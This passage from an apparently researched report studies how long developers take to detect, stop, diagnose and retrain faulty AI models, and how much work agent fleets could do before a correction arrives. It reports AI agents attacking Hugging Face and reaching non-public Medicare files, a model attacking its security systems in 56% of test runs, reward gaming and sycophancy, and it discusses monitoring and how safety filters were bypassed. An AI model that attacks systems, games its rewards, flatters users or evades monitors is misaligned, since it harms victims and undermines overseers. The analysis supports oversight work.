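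OpenAI has since set itself much shorter limits. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in monitoring. For likely breaches of a critical security boundary, the system pages the research, security and safety teams. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

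The second half-hour is the more important change. On June 27 the test kept running because nobody saw enough reason to stop it, whereas under the new rule staff would have needed a reason to let it continue. But the time limits start only when the monitoring detects something, so they don't help with a fault like the one behind the Medicare access, which went undetected for eight weeks. They are also targets, and OpenAI hasn't published how often it meets them. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored.

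OpenAI and Anthropic have also built monitors that can end a task without waiting for a person, and OpenAI has added one to the version of Astra that customers use. But ending a task leaves the other copies running, so someone still has to decide whether a hundred blocked tasks were separate accidents or came from the same fault in the weights.

### Finding the cause

Explaining a fault usually takes longer than establishing what happened. Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and did in hours what it says would normally take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands, so it had to switch to an openly available model on its own computers.

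OpenAI and METR took more than a month to explain why the agents attacked. They published their reports on August 26, 37 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. Three METR investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices between July 29 and August 16. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation also left out OpenAI's earlier training incidents, which were outside their remit.

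Those training incidents may include the cause of the misbehaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address it. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Anthropic was still working on its own incidents on August 31, a month after disclosing them. It hadn't established, for example, whether the models knew that the systems they attacked were real. It suspected that training tasks that reward cheating were partly responsible, and tested this by training a model on 80 such tasks. In cybersecurity simulations, that model attacked systems outside its test environment. Anthropic's publicly available models misbehaved less in the same simulations. This is good evidence that such tasks can produce the behaviour, but not that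 they did so in April.

OpenAI had an early explanation for GPT-4o's flattery by May 2, five days after noticing the problem. It thought that several changes, each of which looked beneficial, had together weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had withdrawn the update before it had this explanation, and could do so safely because the older version contained none of the changes.

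### Why a faulty model may keep running

If stopping were always that easy, retraining time would hardly matter. A developer can have several reasons to leave a faulty model running.

A developer may keep a faulty model online during a repair because customers depend on it. Anthropic's revenue is about $90 million a day, so taking all its models offline for a 30-day repair would cost it about $2.7 billion and would also stop its customers' work. No developer in the incidents described here took a commercial model away from its customers without a replacement. The models that OpenAI shut down in July were for internal research, and GPT-4o's users got the previous version.

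There may also be no earlier version without the fault. Anthropic attributes its incidents partly to its models' habits of explaining away signs that a system is real and taking harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both habits in the documentation for earlier models. Going back one version might make such a fault milder but wouldn't remove it, and customers would lose the newer model's improvements.

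Some faults look minor, as one did when the test was allowed to continue on June 27. Anthropic reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed flagged tasks as false alarms during its training process, which kept flawed tasks in training for too long. Some faults really are minor, and a developer that stopped its model for each of them would hardly ever run it. OpenAI plans to set thresholds for responding to misbehaviour found during training, and the mildest response is to fix the problem before the next run, which would leave the fault in the current model.

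A developer can also decide that the restrictions around a model are good enough. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, and it was still on sale in late August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs when the safeguards used for customers were off. OpenAI justifies keeping Sol on sale by saying that customers never get it without those safeguards, and that retrospective tests suggest they would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

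That may well be right, but the fault is still in the weights. The correction window for Sol has closed only if the safeguards work for all of its users, and the evidence that they do comes from OpenAI's own tests.

### How long retraining takes

A faulty model takes the least time to correct during training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had begun to game its rewards during reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. For instance, it addressed notes to a reviewer who didn't exist. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, changed the tasks and resumed, losing three days of training.

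Correcting a finished model requires either fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small amount of data, or a new training run. The formulas from earlier sections give a rough estimate of the computing time. The table assumes that an H100 can do 1e15 calculations a second in the 16-bit format common in training, and that 40% of this speed goes to useful work. The first two rows use a model the size of Kimi K2.6, with 32 billion active weights, and a hypothetical trillion tokens of training data.

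| Repair | Compute | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a trillion existing tokens | 1.9e23 FLOP | 10,000 H100e | 13 hours |
| RL, where the model first writes the trillion tokens itself | 1.9e23 FLOP, plus the writing | 10,000 H100e | about 2 days |
| New training run the size of GPT-4's | 3e25 FLOP | 100,000 H100e | 9 days |
| New training run 100 times that size | 3e27 FLOP | 870,000 H100e | 100 days |

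The RL row uses Epoch AI's rate of 710 output tokens a second per H100e. It leaves out the time tools take during practice tasks, which can be longer than the time spent generating tokens. The last row would require half the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, which could otherwise run agents.

The computing for a modest repair takes days, while a new model takes months. Which one a developer needs depends on where the fault came from. OpenAI's plans after the Hugging Face incident include changes to RL, which it can apply to existing models. They also include better filtering of the text used at the start of training, which will reach users only with the next model trained from scratch.

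The pauses in 2026 lasted much longer than the computing time in the first two rows. OpenAI stopped RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned RL run until August 28, more than five weeks after it linked its agents to Hugging Face, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1. Anthropic paused its riskier RL tasks for several weeks, and some were still awaiting human review on August 31.

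Most of that time went into work that more chips would not have shortened much. OpenAI used its pause to isolate its research systems more strongly and extend its monitoring, and it had to check each type of work separately before allowing it to resume. Anthropic had a similar problem in April, before any of these disclosures, when it was producing RL tasks faster than it could check them. It froze all changes to the tasks for about a month, rebuilt the system behind them, and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. Each flawed task had to pass a new review before it could go back into training.

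Testing the corrected model adds time, and it helps only if the tests can detect the fault. GPT-4o's update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, so running them again on a repaired version would not have shown whether the sycophancy was fixed. OpenAI decided to add a test for it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built the test that Sol failed in 56% of runs, and Astra, the next model, made no such attempts in the simulation. That result is encouraging, but a developer can write a test like this only after it understands the fault, so a slow diagnosis also delays the release of a trustworthy model.

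### Observed delays

The delays in these incidents are a biased sample. Faults that staff catch within minutes rarely become news, and nobody can count undiscovered faults, which have the longest delays. Most of the 2026 cases also involve models in training or testing, often with safeguards deliberately switched off. GPT-4o is the only case that shows how long a developer takes to withdraw a faulty model from the public, and its developer had the advantages of an obvious fault and an older version to return to. The table gives the shortest and longest delay at each stage among the cases with usable dates.

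| Stage | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the fault to noticing it | 3 days (GPT-4o) | nearly 3 months or more (Anthropic's security tests) |
| Noticing to first stop or restriction | 5.5 hours (OpenAI's alert of July 19) | 8 days (OpenAI's alert of June 27) |
| First restriction to complete stop | about 2 days (GPT-4o) | 10 days (OpenAI's research model) |
| Noticing to a published explanation | 5 days (GPT-4o, early assessment) | over a month, and unfinished (Anthropic's security tests) |
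| Retraining or resuming training | 3 days of training repeated (Mythos Preview) | 39 days (OpenAI's largest RL run) |
| Identifying the incident to telling the victim | same day (Hugging Face) | about 4 weeks (Medicare portal) |

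## How much work agents could do before the correction arrives

In past incidents, faults went unnoticed for anything from three days to about three months. Combining such a delay with a number of agents and a speed gives an estimate of what a faulty model could do before its developer stops it. Two quantities matter:

total work = copies × speed × time

serial depth = speed × time

Total work is the sum of what all the copies do. Serial depth is how far a single line of work can advance when each step depends on the one before. A developer that runs a thousand copies instead of one gets a thousand times the total work but the same serial depth.

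Time here means days of full activity, so a day on which only a tenth of the copies run counts as a tenth of a day. The formulas count all of the faulty model's work, most of which may be good, so they give an upper limit on the work the fault affects.

### Three populations over 21 days

The three populations below come from earlier estimates: the agents Anthropic runs internally, Epoch AI's digital workers, and the copies Dean forecasts for early 2027. A work-year is 250 eight-hour days, or 2,000 hours. An agent running nonstop for 21 days works 504 hours.

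Anthropic's 30,000 agents would work 15 million agent-hours. If each worked at human speed, that would be about 7,500 work-years.

Epoch AI's 7 million workers would each do one human working day of work per day, for a total of 147 million working days, or about 590,000 work-years. The 90% interval around the 7 million gives a range of 34,000 to 25 million work-years.

Dean's 300,000 copies think at roughly 20 times human speed. Before the correction arrives, they would do about 3 billion hours of human work, or 1.5 million work-years. Each copy would do the equivalent of 420 days of nonstop human thinking, which would take a person five years at eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

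| Population | Work-years in 21 days | Work-years in 3 days | Serial depth in 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30,000 agents, at human speed | 7,500 | 1,100 | 21 days of unbroken work |
| Epoch AI's 7 million workers | 590,000 | 84,000 | depends on speed |
| Epoch AI's range | 34,000 to 25 million | 4,800 to 3.6 million | depends on speed |
| Dean's 300,000 copies, at 20 times human speed | 1.5 million | 220,000 | 420 days of unbroken work |

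The assumption that Anthropic's agents work at human speed is generous. In the Bun rewrite, a copy running for 24 hours did about as much work as an engineer does in eight. At that rate, the 30,000 agents would do about 2,500 work-years in 21 days.

Epoch AI's estimate leaves out how fast each copy runs, so it doesn't show how far one copy could get on a task whose steps must be done in order. At 35 tokens a second, a copy writes about 64 million tokens in 21 days. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work on METR's software tasks, so one copy would do 8 to 79 working days of human work in that time. Seven million workers could therefore do an enormous amount of work in three weeks, but none of them could finish a task that takes one person six months and can't be divided.

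Shortening the window from 21 days to 3 divides the total work by seven in every case. It can also keep agents from finishing work that has to happen in order. A problem that takes an expert a full work-year would take one of Dean's copies just over four days, so the copy would finish within a 21-day window but get less than three-quarters of the way through in a 3-day one.

### Why the totals aren't comparable

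Dean's copies do more than twice as much work as Epoch AI's workers, but they write fewer tokens. The 300,000 copies, at 230 tokens a second each, write 6 trillion tokens a day, compared with 19 trillion in Epoch AI's estimate. They do more work because Dean counts each token as a token of human thought, which puts an eight-hour day of human work at about 330,000 tokens, while Epoch AI's median implies 2.7 million.

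The next table converts all three populations at the second rate. For Anthropic's agents it uses 5.5 tokens a second, the speed implied by the company's monitoring figures.

| Population | Tokens written in 21 days | Work-years as first counted | Work-years at 2.7 million tokens a working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30,000 agents | 0.3 trillion | 7,500 | about 440 |
| Epoch AI's 7 million workers | 400 trillion | 590,000 | 590,000 |
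| Dean's 300,000 copies | 125 trillion | 1.5 million | about 180,000 |

The rate fits GPT-5 on software tasks, and later models may need fewer tokens. The Bun rewrite used about 920,000 output tokens per day of human work, a rate that would triple the figures in the last column. At either rate, the output of Anthropic's agents in August 2026 is about 1,300 times smaller than the capacity that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI a year earlier. Much of that gap exists because the Anthropic figure covers agents the company actually ran, while the OpenAI figure covers agents its chips could have run.

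### From thought to actions

Agents act in steps, and in each step the model writes some text and usually calls a tool. If a step uses 1,000 output tokens, the length Epoch AI assumes for a request, and the agent writes 35 tokens a second, each step takes about 29 seconds. One agent can take at most about 3,000 steps a day at that speed, so 30,000 agents could take up to about 90 million steps a day, or 1.9 billion in 21 days.

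Recorded sessions give almost the same number, but for a different reason. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions that 43 developers ran with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The average step had only about 520 output tokens and took the model 11.5 seconds, but the tools took another 16.8 seconds, which allows an agent about 3,050 steps a day.

Anthropic's agents take fewer steps, about 1,100 a day each, going by the company's monitoring figures. Waiting for people probably explains much of the difference. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, waiting for the user made up 92% of the elapsed time, partly because users left sessions open for hours or days. The Decoder reports that Claude Code works for a median of about 45 seconds without human intervention, while the longest 0.1% of stretches exceeded 45 minutes in January 2026. A fleet working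 through long assignments would therefore take more steps than a fleet of the same size that often stops for human input.

### How waiting limits speed

If writing takes up a share w of an agent's time, and the copy starts writing k times as fast, the whole agent speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − w + w ÷ k)

If an agent spends 40% of its time writing, writing 20 times as fast makes it only 1.6 times as fast overall. Even instant writing would make it only 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% of its work would take just as long. This is Amdahl's law.

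The model's share of the time depends heavily on the task. Zhu and colleagues found that the model took 41% of the time between a user's request and the final answer. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of 144 coding tasks, measured 40 to 45%, with the rest going to tools and starting up the software environment. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that running experiments took 90% of the time in one workload, Pi-AutoR. However, *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the model took 71 to 98% of the time across several benchmarks. *AgentLens* (2026) also found that waiting for the model was the largest phase in every agent framework it tested.

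| Workload | Share of time taken by the model | Speed-up if the model is 20 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Pi-AutoR, which runs experiments | at most 10% | at most 1.1 |
| Coding sessions of Zhu and colleagues | 41% | 1.6 |
| Tasks in *AgentCgroup* | 40 to 45% | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Benchmarks in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* | 71 to 98% | 3 to 14 |

The recorded coding sessions are probably the best guide to ordinary software work, since benchmark tasks are usually small and self-contained. For AI research, where agents wait for training runs, the Pi-AutoR figure may be a better guide.

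The agents that Zhu and colleagues studied already wrote about 45 tokens a second, around four times the human thinking speed in Dean's estimate, so their step times need adjusting before they can be applied to Dean's copies. At human thinking speed, their average step would take about 62 seconds. At Dean's 230 tokens a second, it would take 19 seconds, 17 of them tool time. The copy would then be 3.3 times as fast as a human-speed copy, instead of 20 times. In 21 days it would get about as far as a human-speed copy gets in 69 days, compared with 420 days in the first calculation.

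While some copies wait, the developer can run others on the chips to make up for the lost total work, but not the lost serial depth.

Slow tool calls cause most of the waiting. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues studied, calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of tool time. The median step had about 5 seconds of writing and 0.1 seconds of tool time. An agent that only reads files, sends messages or makes requests to websites would spend nearly all its time writing, so it could take around 17,000 steps a day and would get almost the full benefit of faster chips. Some harmful activity needs only these fast tools, so waiting protects much less against an agent that copies data than against one that has to train a model.

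### From actions to finished work

Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026. At that rate, a chain of ten such tasks, each depending on the one before, has about a 6% chance of succeeding if nobody checks the work in between. If software can detect each failure, the agent can retry, and the chain takes only about a third longer than it would without failures. Long chains of dependent tasks are therefore realistic mainly where agents can check their own results.

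Identical copies also tend to repeat each other's work. The nine agents in Anthropic's alignment research soon settled on similar ideas when they started from the same instructions. If 300,000 copies each picked one of 100,000 equally promising ideas at random, they would try about 95,000 of the ideas, and more than two-thirds of their work would repeat another copy's. Copies can avoid this by sharing their results, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack could through their message board.

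Work that passes these hurdles often still needs someone's approval, and two studies of software development measure how much this holds output back.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. The study tracked 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can check before the company adopts them). By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The researchers' more cautious estimate of the increase due to AI is 1.46 times, and the exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

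The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that got automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The proportion of changes that the company later reversed stayed about the same, which is reassuring, although it doesn't account for defects that nobody has found yet.

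Similarly, the company's spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Those who adopted every generation of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They also saved 180% more changes, worked on 50% more projects and made 30% more software releases. The 30% leaves out any effect of agents that work alone because those agents can't release software directly, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* In four app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in total use.

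Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one input is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights on the two inputs (an assumption for illustration), the model gives:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the AI's input and H is human effort, both set to 1 at the start. Doubling A raises the stage's output by 21%, and raising A without limit raises it by only 26%. If this holds for other work, a company that already has plenty of agents gains almost nothing from adding more until it also increases human effort.

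Both studies cover months or years, so they don't show what a sudden increase in agent work would do in three weeks. Human stages held back releases on GitHub, but at the company that He and colleagues studied, more work went through with less human checking. Review therefore limits a faulty model's output only as long as the organisation keeps requiring it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found the same tendency in the public code of 224 organisations. Among the people and accounts that submitted the most changes, the share of changes that got a formal human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

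### Harm that needs few actions

A fault can do damage without producing much finished work. A single OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on the Medicare portal. Hugging Face's investigators reviewed about 17,000 recorded events from the attack on its systems, which is fewer than one for every 100,000 steps that 30,000 agents could take in 21 days.

These actions also skip the stages that slow down ordinary work. An agent that uses stolen credentials needs nobody's permission, unlike a company releasing an app, which needs reviewers to approve the app and customers to want it. Once data has spread to other people's computers, nobody can recall it the way a developer can reverse a bad code change.

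A rare fault is likely to appear somewhere in a large population of agents. The table shows how often a fault would appear among 30,000 agents that together take 90 million steps a day, assuming it appears at random.

| How often the fault appears | Expected wait for the first case | Cases in 3 days | Cases in 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in a million steps | 16 minutes | 270 | 1,900 |
| Once in a billion steps | 11 days | 0.3 | 1.9 |

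No realistic correction would prevent the first case of the more common fault, and a shorter window only reduces the number of cases. The rarer fault has about a 24% chance of occurring at least once in 3 days and about an 85% chance in 21 days, so a correction within 3 days would probably prevent any cases. Testing a single agent for 21 days, about 63,000 steps, would have only a 6% chance of revealing even the more common fault.

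Assuming randomness is optimistic, because identical copies respond similarly to the same trigger. If a certain date or phrase sets off the fault, thousands of copies could misbehave at once. Shared weights also make it less effective for copies to check each other's work. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of serious mistakes. If their errors are independent, 1% of the mistakes will get past both. If they are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, the full 10% could.

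### Inspecting the record

After the developer stops the agents, it has to find out what they did. Thirty thousand agents each writing 35 tokens a second produce about a million tokens a second. At an ordinary reading speed of 5.3 tokens a second, about 200,000 people would have to read without pause to keep up, which would take more than 800,000 full-time employees. If each agent wrote 5.5 tokens a second, as Anthropic's figures imply, about 31,000 people would have to read without pause.

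Judging by the totals from Zhu and colleagues, tools and users added roughly three times as much new text to the record as the agents wrote. An investigator often needs that text too, for example to see whether an agent had any sign that a system was real.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic's automated review flags one to two transcripts in every thousand. It flags about 100,000 a week, so the company must be producing 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People see about 50 of them a week, at most one in a million. Three weeks of faulty work would leave 150 to 300 million transcripts, and METR already needed AI to get through about 1,300 from the Hugging Face attack.

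AI inspectors are the only practical way to cover a record of this size. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses 20% as much compute as the work it checks. At that rate, inspecting 21 days of work would take about four days on the chips that produced it.

Choosing a model to inspect the record is difficult. The faulty model may fail to detect its own fault, and an older model may be too weak to follow what the newer one did. Inspection can be much faster when it targets something specific, such as a particular server or a stolen password, so a developer that understands the fault can search the record with far less work.

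### Which inputs matter

The table shows the range of each input in the evidence so far and how much varying that input changes the total work when the others stay fixed.

| Input | Range | Effect on total work |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 30,000 running, against 0.8 to 3 million that Anthropic's compute could support | 27 to 100 times |
| Tokens for a human working day | 240,000 to 8 million | 33 times |
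| Days before the developer stops the model | 3 to 90 | 30 times |
| Share still running in a 30-day repair, after four days of full activity | none to all | 8.5 times |
| Growth in internal agent use, doubling every month | 21 days | adds 28% |
| Growth in chips, 3.4 times a year | 21 days | adds 3.6% |

The stock of chips grows about 7% in the 21-day window, but the new chips are available for only part of that time, so they add only about 3.5% to the total work. A developer can increase its number of agents much faster than its number of chips by moving chips from other uses, so a doubling of use within a month is a more realistic worry than new hardware.

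The developer controls the number of agents and the length of the window, while the value of a token only converts the estimate into human terms. To find how many harmful actions are possible, one can skip that conversion and count steps. If the work has to happen in order, the number of agents doesn't matter either, and the result depends only on the speed of one copy, the time it spends waiting and the length of the window.
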